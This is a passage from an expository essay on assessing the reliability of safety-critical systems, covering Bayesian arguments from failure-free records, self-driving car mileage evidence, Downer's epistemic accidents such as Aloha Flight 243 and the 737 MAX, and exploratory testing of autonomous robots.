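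Testing is still worthwhile when p is high, because a system that has a fault may have a very bad one. The first software delivered for the Space Shuttle had a bug that could disrupt more than one in a hundred start-ups, and the Ariane 5 guidance fault was certain to destroy the rocket. Bertolino and Strigini note that realistic testing would quickly expose faults like these.

One failure reduces the guarantee in the last four rows of the table to zero, because the system then certainly has a fault and the engineer has said nothing about how unreliable a faulty system might be. Salako and Muhammad defend this result as an accurate account of what such limited beliefs can support, though it can look excessive after thousands of successes. An engineer who wants to keep some confidence after a failure needs evidence for a further belief, for instance that the system would fail only rarely even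 if it had a fault.

This kind of caution requires a much longer record without failures. In one example, an assessor wants a 99% chance that a system will handle its next 46 demands. A conventional analysis, which assumes every failure probability is equally likely, requires 4,602 demands without a failure. Conservative analyses that keep only parts of that assumption require between about 39,000 and 47,000. If the system fails on one demand, the conventional total rises to 9,229 and the conservative totals to between about 52,000 and 63,000.

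### Letting the fleet grow with the record

Regulators do not need confidence in an aircraft's entire service life when it enters service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 family, which had made more than 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000. But only a few aircraft fly in the first six months, so the tests need to support a forecast only for those flights. If nothing goes wrong, the first six months become part of the record and support a forecast for the next six, with a larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby call this *bootstrapping*. In their round figures, if the first year of service involves 100,000 hours and p is 0.95, then 10,000 hours of testing are enough, which they consider perfectly feasible.

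Whether this avoids the 114,000 years depends mostly on p. With p = 0.95, the formula allows up to a 3.6% chance of failure in a period ten times as long as the record. Few people would accept that risk in the first year for a failure that would destroy an airliner. Slower growth lowers the limit to 1.3% per period if each new period doubles the total experience, and to about 0.2% if each adds a tenth. There are then many more periods, but the risk over all of them together never exceeds the original 5%. Bootstrapping can't reduce that total, which only a higher p can do, but it does make a bad fault likely to appear while few people are exposed to it and the operator can still ground a small fleet.

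### What could justify the belief

One possible source for p is the developer's earlier work. If a method has succeeded in all n projects that used it, and nobody had any other reason to trust or doubt it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company would need 18 successes out of 18 to reach 95%. The projects would also have to resemble the new one, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs. The company also can't know that its 18 earlier systems were fault-free, only that they haven't failed yet. Zhao and colleagues point out that even a long history isn't enough to distinguish a system with no faults from one whose faults almost never cause a failure.

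Bertolino and Strigini describe two cases in which a p above 0.9 is plausible. In the first, the program is tiny and heavily checked, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. In the second, the claim concerns one specific kind of failure that a formal proof excludes. They thought that statistics on how often such proofs turn out to be wrong could help quantify the belief, but nobody was collecting such statistics in 1998. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that this was still so. The bug hunts in IronFleet and CompCert provide the sort of evidence they wanted, but only for a handful of systems, which is a small sample.

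Both cases depend on knowledge of the design, so they offer little for a large learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby say that systems with such components may be ineligible for conservative Bayesian inference, because the usual assurance methods, which supply p, do not suit them. Also, a network that recognises pedestrians will certainly misjudge some images, so the probability that it is fault-free in that sense is practically zero. A small network with a proof about one precisely stated behaviour is a better candidate for this kind of inference.

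Zhao and colleagues suggest two ways around this for self-driving cars. Developers can base their prior confidence on a guard, such as a conventionally assured safety subsystem that stops the car. Or they can state how confident they are that the car's failure rate is below some target, rather than that the car has no faults. It is easier to be confident in a target because it allows for some failures, but that confidence still needs evidence. The sources Zhao and colleagues suggest include simulations and verification of the safety subsystem, which help only as far as the simulator is realistic and the subsystem can catch the learned part's mistakes.

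### How many miles a self-driving car needs

In 2016, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the classical calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To claim with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

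Prior confidence changes the first figure considerably. Suppose a developer can justify 90% confidence that its car is at least a hundred times safer than the average driver. By the formula that Zhao and colleagues derive, about 69 million miles without a death would then be enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as that driver. Starting with 50% confidence raises the requirement to 273 million miles. This is almost the same as RAND's number, which is therefore roughly what a cautious person with no strong opinion should demand. A sceptic who starts with 10% confidence would need about 480 million miles.

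Fleets have since driven that far. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, put its total in September at 270 million autonomous miles. The record includes failures. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, and 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, a reduction of 95%. Those figures imply that its cars had about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers. About three of them caused serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58.

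The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently found a similar advantage. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police. The comparison covered 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion miles driven by humans, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

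For ordinary crashes, this is strong evidence that doesn't depend on any prior belief about the design, because the events are common enough to count and the differences are too large to be luck. The evidence about deaths is weaker because they are much rarer. At the 2016 human rate, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even a record with none would fall just short of RAND's threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby also say it is widely accepted that self-driving cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing a hundredfold improvement by the classical method would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, about a hundred times Waymo's total.

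Claims about events that have never happened are even weaker. Claims Journal quotes a comment on the IIHS data that Waymo's cars "have never run off the road into trees", as human drivers sometimes do. If that is true of all 50 million miles in the study, the classical rule supports a rate below about one in 17 million miles. This is a useful limit on how often it happens, but it does not show that the cars cannot do it.

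### Records from other roads and other software

Every calculation here assumes that the future will resemble the record, but the IIHS results varied widely by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the robotaxis crashed slightly more often than human drivers, on a small sample. Someone who had only the Phoenix record would have expected too large a reduction in San Francisco. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so their record is little guide to how they would perform on unmapped country lanes.

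An old record can still be useful after conditions change, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of it an assessor can keep. In its example, a car has driven through a winter without failing and now faces summer in the same city. Weather and traffic statistics suggest that dangerous situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. For each season, the assessor also starts out 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 driving scenarios. The assessor needs to support the claim that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

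In that example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 clean summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios already complete, the winter scenarios raise confidence in the claim from 84.4% to 89.9%. More winter driving soon stops helping, because it can't remove the 10% doubt that summer is no worse. The ratio would differ with other starting beliefs, but doubt about whether old evidence still applies will always limit how much it can add.

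Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work. Updates are probably the harder case. Weather records can support a belief that driving is easier in summer than in winter, but no evidence that simple can show that a retrained network is no worse than the old one, because training that corrects a hundred mistakes may introduce a new one. Waymo's software changed over its 270 million miles, so an assessor who adds them all together is assuming that no update made the car more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues offer a partial defence of this assumption. If a conventional safety subsystem catches most of the learned part's mistakes, the failure rate of the whole car may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this a first approximation, because each new version makes different mistakes for the subsystem to catch.

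Records can also mislead by leaving out detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car needs to intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger, but a log may record only that it failed. The missing detail doesn't affect the conclusion while there are no failures, but it can matter a great deal after one. In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, and two assessors both try to be cautious about what follows. The first uses a model with only one kind of failure and would ask for roughly ten billion more correct decisions to regain the earlier level of trust. The second takes the type of failure into account and would ask for about ten trillion, or, with weaker prior evidence,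 would find no number sufficient.

Finally, the hours or miles in a record have to be independent of one another. A car that covers the same quiet route 1,000 times has not faced 1,000 separate tests, and if it fails in heavy rain, it may fail repeatedly until the rain stops. In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad cite earlier calculations in which even small departures from independence changed the conclusions significantly. To judge a record, an assessor therefore needs to know where and when the cars drove and which software they were running, as well as how many miles they covered.

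## Whether anyone can know that the knowledge is complete

An assessor has to know something about what makes a car fail before deciding whether rain or a software update matters to its record. Philosophers sometimes call this the *problem of relevance*, the difficulty of knowing that a test or model includes every factor that matters. Downer argues that tests and models cannot, because of this problem, establish in advance that an airliner or a nuclear reactor is as reliable as regulators require, however carefully engineers work.

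### Downer's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A certificate for a new design depends on tests and models, because the design has no service record yet.
2. Every test or model includes only the factors that somebody judged relevant.
3. The factors that might be relevant have no limit.
4. So no finite series of checks can show that nobody has missed one.
5. A claim of one failure in a billion hours leaves almost no room for a miss.

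The bird tests on jet engines illustrate the second step. Engineers run an engine at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, which someone judged relevant. Experts still disagree about what type of bird to use, how many, and at what speed. Engineers can give reasons for each choice, but they can't use another test to confirm that they have thought of every choice, because that test would also depend on choices.

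Everyone can overlook the same factor. In 1982, a Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. According to Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, the industry had considered losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft descended below the ash, and it landed safely in Jakarta. The engines were not independent, because ash could stop them all at once, and nobody had included ash in the model.

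Some engineers agree with the fourth step. In *Emergence as a Subject of Research, Research Methods, and Engineering Knowledge*, Ferris considers whether engineers could predict everything that parts will do once assembled. He lists practical obstacles, such as missing data and the amount of computation required, and adds that engineers cannot know whether they know all the relevant factors.

Some claims, though, need only a limited number of checks even when the number of factors is unlimited. The warehouse buffer calculation holds whatever the software does, so engineers mainly have to check for other sources of energy. No single quantity limits the checks in this way for a whole airliner.

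The fifth step is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose engineers calculate a rate of one failure in a billion hours and are 99% sure that their model omits nothing important. If it does omit something, suppose the equipment fails once in 100,000 hours. The expected rate, allowing for both possibilities, is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is a hundred times the target. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt about the model, so better parts would hardly change it. Even if the engineers were 99.99% sure, the expected rate would still be twice the target.

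Higher reliability targets also make omissions more likely. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, points out that engineers designing a system to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours must understand events that happen about that rarely. For each tenfold improvement, they must also understand events ten times rarer, which they are less likely to have encountered or imagined.

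### Epistemic accidents and normal accidents

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, defines an *epistemic accident* as one that happens because an assumption about a technology proves false, although people had good reasons to hold it beforehand. He contrasts it with the *normal accident*, a concept the sociologist Charles Perrow introduced in 1984. In a normal accident, several small failures that would be harmless separately combine in a way nobody anticipated.

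Perrow's best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled the cooling water. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck, and its indicator showed the wrong position. Engineers learned nothing new about valves or lights from this, since they already knew both could fail.

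Perrow expected such accidents in systems that are both complex (their parts interact in unfamiliar ways) and tightly coupled (trouble spreads before anyone can intervene). Epistemic accidents depend more on novelty. An aircraft panel made from a new composite material, for example, is neither complex nor tightly coupled, but engineers have less experience with how it ages.

The two kinds of accident also differ in what people can learn from them. The combination of faults at Three Mile Island might never occur again, so guarding against that exact combination prevents little. A false belief about a material, however, affects every aircraft that uses it in the same way. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up in flight. Investigators had not yet found the cause, metal fatigue, when another Comet broke up three months later. Once engineers know that a belief is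 false, they can correct every design that depends on it, and a later accident from the same cause would no longer count as epistemic.

Downer concludes that some accidents will happen whatever engineers and regulators do. This is plausible for engineering as a whole but harder to establish for any particular accident, because critics can ask whether the false belief behind the accident was still reasonable at the time.

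### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's main example is an accident in Hawaii on 28 April 1988. An Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 left Hilo for Honolulu with 95 people aboard. As it levelled off at 24,000 feet, about 18 feet of the cabin's roof and upper walls tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft to her death, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots managed to land on Maui.

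According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a review of the accident and its lessons, the cabin's skin consisted of thin aluminium panels that overlapped by about three inches. Three rows of rivets and a layer of glue held each overlap together, and the designers intended the glue to carry the load when the cabin was pressurized. The glue set at room temperature, so workers had to keep it as cold as dry ice until shortly before use. If it warmed too early, or if water condensed in the joint, it bonded poorly.

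Where the glue failed, moisture got in and corroded the metal, which loosened more glue. The rivets then had to carry the load. The holes for their heads went through the full thickness of the outer panel and left a sharp edge, where cracks could easily start.

Boeing designed the fuselage to allow for cracks up to 40 inches long. Reinforcing bands called tear straps crossed the skin every ten inches to divert a growing crack, so that a small flap of skin would open and let the air out without destroying the cabin. Boeing tested this by driving blades through pressurised sections. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in the design goal, without producing a major crack. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, more than the design goal but far fewer than the test had simulated.

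The test section, however, was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had defective joints and had operated in warm, salty air. Tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring rivets, a condition called multiple-site damage. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed they could not grow from invisible to 40 inches between two inspections. On this aircraft they suddenly joined into one crack that the straps could not stop.

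Boeing later tested multiple-site damage, which its earlier work had represented poorly. Maclin's *Performance of Fuselage Pressure Structure*, a Boeing paper, describes a joint with a long crack that opened in a flap and released its pressure safely. Similar joints burst when engineers added small saw cuts to imitate multiple-site damage. Cracks shorter than 0.03 inches at every rivet hole could weaken a joint significantly.

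Boeing had partly accounted for multiple-site damage. Fatigue tests on its earlier 707 had produced cracks at many rivets, but these had still ended in a harmless flap. A retired 737 section behaved the same way in another test. The engineers had therefore considered the right factor, but not at its worst. Engineers need to know how severe each relevant factor can become, as well as which factors are relevant.

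So far the accident fits Downer's definition well. His further claim that it was neither foreseeable nor preventable is hard to reconcile with the aircraft's history. Airlines began reporting corrosion in these joints in 1970, and Boeing stopped using the glue in 1972. Reports that the tear straps were coming unglued began in 1974. By 1987 airlines had found fatigue cracks in several joints, and Boeing advised them to inspect the full set. The FAA made this compulsory only for the two joints it thought most likely to crack, partly because of the work involved. Boeing had advised airlines to inspect the joint that failed, but the FAA had not required it.

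Aloha's maintenance was also poor. The airline scheduled its heaviest inspections by hours flown, although this kind of fatigue depends mainly on the number of flights. Its flights averaged only 24 minutes, so its aircraft accumulated flights about twice as fast as Boeing had assumed. Aloha had repaired one of the two joints covered by the FAA's order, but investigators found cracks in that joint that the required inspection could have detected. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that eight times in five years, the fuselage had cracked or corroded seriously enough to require a report to the FAA. On the day of the accident, a passenger noticed a crack while boarding but did not tell the crew.

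The National Transportation Safety Board named Aloha Airlines' failure to detect the damage as the probable cause. The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* also lists weak supervision by the FAA and the lack of a permanent repair for a known manufacturing problem. The board voted four to one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* (1989). Joseph Nall, the dissenter, wanted to spread responsibility across the whole airline system. The airline maintained that the cracks could not be detected. The FAA later received reports of similar cracks in other airlines' aircraft, which supports Nall's view that the problem was wider than Aloha.

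The belief that the straps would turn any crack into a harmless flap was reasonable at first, but it was false. It also led the industry to forgo inspections that could have revealed the error. When the industry drew up extra inspections for ageing aircraft, it left out the thin fuselage skin because it expected a flap to be obvious without a special search. Even without understanding how the cracks would join, a careful inspection of the joints on Boeing's list would probably have been enough to prevent the accident.

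### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake sent a tsunami over the flood defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The water disabled backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Downer's *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019) suggests that this was an epistemic accident "at least in part". The defences worked as designed, but the designers had planned for too small a tsunami because they had assumed too small an earthquake. Regulators then checked the defences with models that included the same assumption, so the check could not expose the error.

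Downer says the assumption reflected the best seismology available when the designers planned the plant. He acknowledges that it was arguably outdated by the time of the accident, citing a 2011 article by Nöggerath and colleagues. He concedes that Fukushima is a weaker example of an epistemic accident if operators have a duty to update their plants as the science changes.

They surely do have that duty, since the plant's safety in 2011 depended on the largest wave that could arrive then, whatever scientists had believed in the 1960s. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The estimate was contested, and the company asked for more research instead of raising its defences. The wave that came three years later was roughly as high as the engineers had calculated. The original assumption may have been a reasonable mistake, but by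 2011 the company had specific grounds to doubt it.

### Good enough, or free of serious doubt

Many engineers would find Downer's argument too philosophical to matter, and he discusses two versions of this objection. Vincenti described engineering as a practical discipline, concerned more with usefulness than with truth. The historian Edward Constant remarked that "most of our stuff works most of the time", whatever philosophers say about knowledge.

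Downer agrees with Constant about most machines. A phone that crashes once a year is still useful, even though its designers have missed something. But the reply does not cover equipment that may fail only once in a billion hours, because working "most of the time" is a much weaker standard. A device that failed every 10,000 hours would meet Constant's standard but fail 100,000 times as often as the aviation target allows.

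Bloomfield and Rushby offer a better reply. They require an assurance case to be *indefeasible* rather than certain, meaning that no credible doubt about it remains unresolved. Assessors must actively look for reasons the case might be wrong, and then refute each one, change the system, or show that the remaining risk is too small to matter.

On his web page at the research institute SRI, Rushby explains how to organise that search. The lowest claims in a case are about the world, such as that a specification suits its intended use, and assessors must weigh the evidence for them. The steps from these claims to the top one should be simple logic, with each set of smaller claims fully implying the larger one. This confines doubt about the system to the evidence, where assessors can look for it.

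Anyone who applied this standard honestly would have rejected the safety arguments behind both accidents before they happened. Once airlines reported that tear straps were coming unglued, nobody could have relied on the straps without resolving that doubt. TEPCO's own calculation also raised a doubt that someone had to resolve. Rushby and Bloomfield's standard therefore guards well against ignoring what people already know.

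It would have been much less useful to the crew of the 747. In 1981, experts would have told an assessor who asked about all four engines stopping together that this was not credible. Whether a doubt is credible depends on what people know at the time, so a case can fully meet the standard and still omit something that nobody has imagined.

Before the first flight, therefore, the standard doesn't establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours. A thorough search for doubts might justify 95% or 99% confidence that no dangerous fault exists, but even 99% can leave the expected failure rate far above the target, as the earlier calculation shows. Rushby doesn't claim otherwise. He relies on bootstrapping to cover the fleet's whole life of about a billion hours, so on his account, too, people learn much of what they need to know after certification.

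### The aviation paradox

Yet the predictions for airliners have mostly come true. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft almost continuously for decades, so the fleet eventually accumulates enough hours to check the predictions the regulator accepted at the start. For most modern types, the record is consistent with the target. Downer calls this the *aviation paradox*: experts seem to have predicted something they could not have learned from their tests and models.

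His solution is that regulators actually rely on how earlier airliners performed, rather than on those tests and models. They satisfy themselves that the changes do no harm, and expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable. An army judges its rifles' reliability in much the same way, by how often they have failed.

This works only if new aircraft closely resemble old ones. Downer uses the term *design stability* for the industry's reluctance to adopt anything others have not already tried at length. Composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, which replace mechanical links to the pilot's controls with electronic signals, promised to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades.

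Stability explains how people can predict reliability but not how airliners became so reliable. Downer attributes that to what Constant called *recursive practice*, in which engineers investigate failures in detail and use the findings to refine the next design. Investigators have, for example, spent years searching the ocean floor for wreckage. What they learn is often about a particular joint or alloy, so it remains useful only while designs stay similar.

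Downer's explanation is persuasive for aircraft structures, but it fits software less well, since even a small change to a program can make its past record poor evidence. Yet Rushby, writing while investigators were still examining the 737 MAX crashes, said that software faults had caused no airliner crashes or serious incidents. He distinguished faulty software from software that correctly carries out a bad requirement. If he is right, disciplined writing and checking of the software probably partly explain this safety record, along with the software's resemblance to earlier programs.

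### Concorde and nuclear reactors

If reliability comes from staying close to a familiar design, aircraft that depart from it should be less reliable. Downer's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew from 1976 to 2003. It had an unusual wing, a nose that tilted so the pilots could see the runway, and alloys chosen to withstand the heat of flying at more than twice the speed of today's airliners.

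Concorde had only one fatal crash in 27 years, near Paris in July 2000, but the 14 aircraft that entered service made only about 50,000 flights in total. Boeing 737s made about 232 million over the same period. Downer concludes that Concorde was roughly ten times less reliable than conventional airliners, and that regulators should not have approved such an unprecedented design.

One crash is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. If Concorde's true rate had been one crash per million flights, the chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights would still have been about 5%. The cause also does not fit the theory well. A tyre ran over a strip of metal and burst, and its debris ruptured a fuel tank. Concorde's tyres had burst dozens of times before, sometimes damaging the tanks, so its operators already knew about the danger. Concorde does show how little a clean record means for a small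 fleet, since it had flown for 24 years without a death before the crash.

Nuclear reactors have the same problem on a larger scale. About 400 were operating in early 2011. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their total hours would be a tenth of what was needed to demonstrate the required reliability. A rough check supports him for a target like aviation's. Four hundred reactors running continuously from 1954 to 2011 would have accumulated about 200 million hours, while the classical method needs three billion.

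Reactors also differ from each other far more than airliners do. They come in several basic types, each with successive generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local risks such as earthquakes and floods. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that the designs of those plants had little bearing on the safety of others. If so, one reactor's good record also has limited relevance to the safety of another. Downer infers that nuclear regulators have to predict reliability from tests and models, while aviation regulators only appear to.

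This is a serious problem for claims about a whole plant. It is less serious for the plant's emergency shutdown system, which acts so rarely that engineers can test it on many more demands than it will ever face. They have no comparable way to test how large a tsunami will be.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX is a harder case for Downer's explanation, because it was a new version of one of the most familiar airliners in the world. The FAA certified it by amending a type certificate from 1967. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

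Rushby traces the crashes to a conflict between old and new parts of the design. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's large, efficient engines high and far forward. When the aircraft met the air at a steep angle, the engine casings produced lift that helped raise the nose. The pilot then needed less force on the controls to keep pulling up, which certification rules did not allow. Boeing added MCAS, a function that restored the force by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

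At first, MCAS acted only if one sensor measured a steep angle and another measured unusually high acceleration, conditions that are rare in airline flying. Boeing later extended MCAS to gentler manoeuvres and dropped the acceleration requirement, so a single faulty angle sensor could trigger it in ordinary flight. In both accidents, MCAS apparently pushed the nose down soon after take-off, and the pilots could not work out what was happening in time to recover. Boeing had not told pilots the details of MCAS because it regarded it as part of how the aircraft handled, not as part of the flight control system.

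The MCAS software did what Boeing had specified, so verifying it against that specification would not have exposed the problem. The mistake was in deciding what MCAS should do and predicting what would happen if it acted at the wrong moment.

The design's reliance on one sensor should have been enough to stop it under the rule against catastrophic single failures. But Boeing had classed the failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond with an existing procedure. American accident investigators reported in September 2019 that Boeing had checked this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. The simulation left out the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude alerts that a faulty sensor could also set off. These alerts mattered, and engineers could have found them by tracing what else used the sensor's signal.

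Downer rightly attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, not to beliefs that nobody could have known were false. Still, the MAX exposes a weakness in relying on design stability. The record of earlier 737s was good evidence about the MAX only to the extent that the differences didn't matter, and somebody had to judge whether they did. Downer notes that regulators can require more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification but can't define exactly where one ends and the other begins. Similarity to an earlier design leaves fewer differences to judge, but they still have to be judged, and the similarity can make people less inclined to examine them.

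Even complete knowledge of a design cannot protect an aircraft that leaves the factory without some of its parts. A third MAX accident resulted from this kind of assembly error rather than from a mistaken theory. In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight. Flying's *NTSB Determines Probable Cause of Door Plug Accident* reports that Boeing workers had removed the panel in the factory and failed to put back the four bolts that secured it. According to NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, nobody had documented the work properly, so no one inspected it.

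### How much of a certificate is prediction

For a conventional airliner, engineers mostly need to predict the effects of what has changed since the last design, because the service record of earlier aircraft supports the rest. That record makes the one-in-a-billion figure more trustworthy than the calculation alone could justify, but only for aircraft that closely resemble many others already flown. The same figure would be much less trustworthy for an aircraft as novel as Concorde was, because almost everything would depend on tests and models.

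The calculation is still worth doing, because it gives better grounds for rejecting a design than for approving one. If engineers find that two likely failures would together destroy an aircraft, they have good reason to change the design, because an overlooked factor is unlikely to make it safe. A favourable result is less reliable, since one overlooked factor can overturn it. For example, a calculation that treated a wrongly triggered MCAS as a possible catastrophe would have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor, but it could not have shown that the MAX had no other flaws.

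Regulators also change their requirements as they learn. After the Aloha accident, the FAA began requiring manufacturers to show, with full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread cracking will not occur within an aircraft's planned service life. It also made corrosion control programmes mandatory. Neither change helps with a danger that nobody has encountered yet, so people still need to check certified aircraft for problems that the design work missed.

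Even a known danger can take years to deal with. In December 1998, a Delta Air Lines technician working on a Boeing 727 happened to notice two cracks in its skin. They were the visible ends of a 20-inch crack, which had formed when small cracks at neighbouring rivets joined, as they had on the Aloha aircraft ten years earlier. The 727 had made 55,439 flights, fewer than the 60,000 it was designed for. Boeing had recommended inspecting that area in 1993, and the FAA had made the inspections compulsory in June 1998, but the deadline for this aircraft was still more than six months away.

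## Experiment and discovery in developing autonomous systems

The designers of the Delta 727 in which a technician noticed cracks could explain how the plane should behave. Developers of robots and self-driving cars often can't do this for their systems, so they learn much of what a system does by running it.

Even a modest machine can meet situations nobody has listed. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2020) gives the example of a robot that parks customers' cars. A customer might ask whether the robot would notice a child left in the back seat or a dog under the car, and how it would react to someone chasing it and shouting. Engineers can test for each of these situations once somebody has thought of it, but they can't test every combination of objects and events, because the number of combinations grows exponentially and new kinds of object keep appearing.

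Autonomous systems are also given goals rather than the procedures that conventional machines follow. Lee's program for the hospital laboratory listed every step the valves had to take. Harel and colleagues describe a driverless vehicle that delivers packages around a factory and plans its own actions. Such a vehicle may repeat a path so precisely that it wears away the floor or the grass. Its developers neither instructed it to do this nor prohibited it, so they would probably learn of the problem from someone who saw the damage.

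Learned components also make it harder to certify what a system will not do. In older AI systems, a designer could use an unwanted result to correct the model that produced it. With machine learning, as Schiaffonati explains in *Explorative Experiments* (2022), later changes are mostly trial and error. She cites research on neural networks that help a vehicle recognise places it has visited. Some networks trained to classify whole scenes did this better than networks trained to recognise objects, which nobody could have predicted without running them.

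Developing autonomous systems through experiment and discovery fits badly with the standards for safety-critical systems. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, says those standards require developers to fully establish at design time that a product is trustworthy, and then to leave it unchanged. Aircraft makers buy enough microprocessors in advance for an estimated 50 years of production. Tesla, by contrast, was updating its cars' software every month. Sifakis expects engineers of autonomous systems to rely less on correctness at design time and more on adaptation in service, though he still wants them to work rigorously.

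### Explorative experiments

Schiaffonati uses the term *explorative experiment* for a test that investigates what a technical artefact can and can't do in its surroundings, without a well-formed theory to guide it. In a controlled experiment, by contrast, a chemist who suspects a catalyst speeds up a reaction runs the reaction with and without it and keeps everything else the same. The hypothesis determines in advance which factor to change and which result would count against it. The developers of a robot may not yet know which factors matter. Suppose they modelled only obstacles with straight sides, and the robot then meets a round pillar. It may misperceive the pillar, choose a bad way around it or fail to carry out a good one. The developers learn which only by running the robot in the room.

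The purpose of the experiments differs too. A physicist wants to know how an electron behaves, and an electron has no function to perform well or badly. A robot does have a function, so its developers judge whether it works well enough and look for ways to improve it. The people who run the experiments are usually also the people who built the robot. In the natural sciences, experimenters are supposed to be independent of what they study, to limit the effect of their prejudices, but Schiaffonati thinks such independence is often unrealistic for complex machines.

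Her main example is a team of robots that enters a building after a gas leak, maps it and reports where the victims are. The designers can choose robots that communicate over long distances but move slowly, or robots that move faster but have to stay closer together. Which configuration finds more victims in the time available depends on the building, and no existing method can predict this before the robots go in. The designers can try both, compare the number of victims found with the number who were there, change the design and try again.

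Developers could run a controlled experiment by sending both configurations into the same ten training buildings and comparing the results. That would be a good test, but they would still have to judge whether a real damaged building resembles those ten. Exploration is therefore most useful early on, when it can reveal that round pillars or thick walls matter. Once developers know this, they can state a precise claim and ask someone independent to try to refute it. Certification needs this independent test because designers who test their own robot are likely to try the conditions they already had in mind.

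### Experimenting on people who haven't agreed

An explorative experiment in a real building or on a public road exposes people to a machine that its makers don't fully understand. Schiaffonati adopts sixteen ethical conditions for such experiments from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and groups them under principles from medical ethics. Seven concern avoiding harm, two concern doing good, and seven concern justice and respect for people's autonomy.

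Several of the conditions about harm are also good engineering practice. Developers should first learn what they can by other means, such as laboratory tests. They should monitor the robot, limit the damage it can do, and be able and willing to stop the experiment, for instance with a large red button. They should expand gradually, starting with small buildings that contain no victims. Another condition is to avoid committing too early to one technology. A team that has invested heavily in wheeled robots may keep using them where flying ones would work better, because switching is expensive.

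The conditions about autonomy are much harder to meet. Someone trapped under rubble can't give informed consent. Schiaffonati suggests fitting robots with lights and sounds so that victims notice them, letting conscious victims refuse to have a robot carry them, and asking former victims to help plan the experiments. A democratically legitimate body could also approve the work on the public's behalf. These are sensible substitutes, but none gives victims the choice that a volunteer in a medical trial has. People who share a road with a self-driving car don't have that choice either.

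### What a common foundation would have to supply

Harel and colleagues argue that developers of autonomous systems lack a shared engineering foundation, which they call *autonomics*. They describe three gaps.

Developers lack good ways to specify behaviour. Suppose a company wants to automate floor cleaning. The specification could describe actions (where to sweep), objects (which kinds of dirt to remove) or results (what the floor should look like afterwards). It would also have to cover situations such as a cable in the way or a vase that might break. Goals can also conflict. The owner of a chemical plant might want a delivery vehicle to drive carefully through a stop sign when a delivery is very urgent, while the vehicle's manufacturer might insist on full compliance to limit its own liability.

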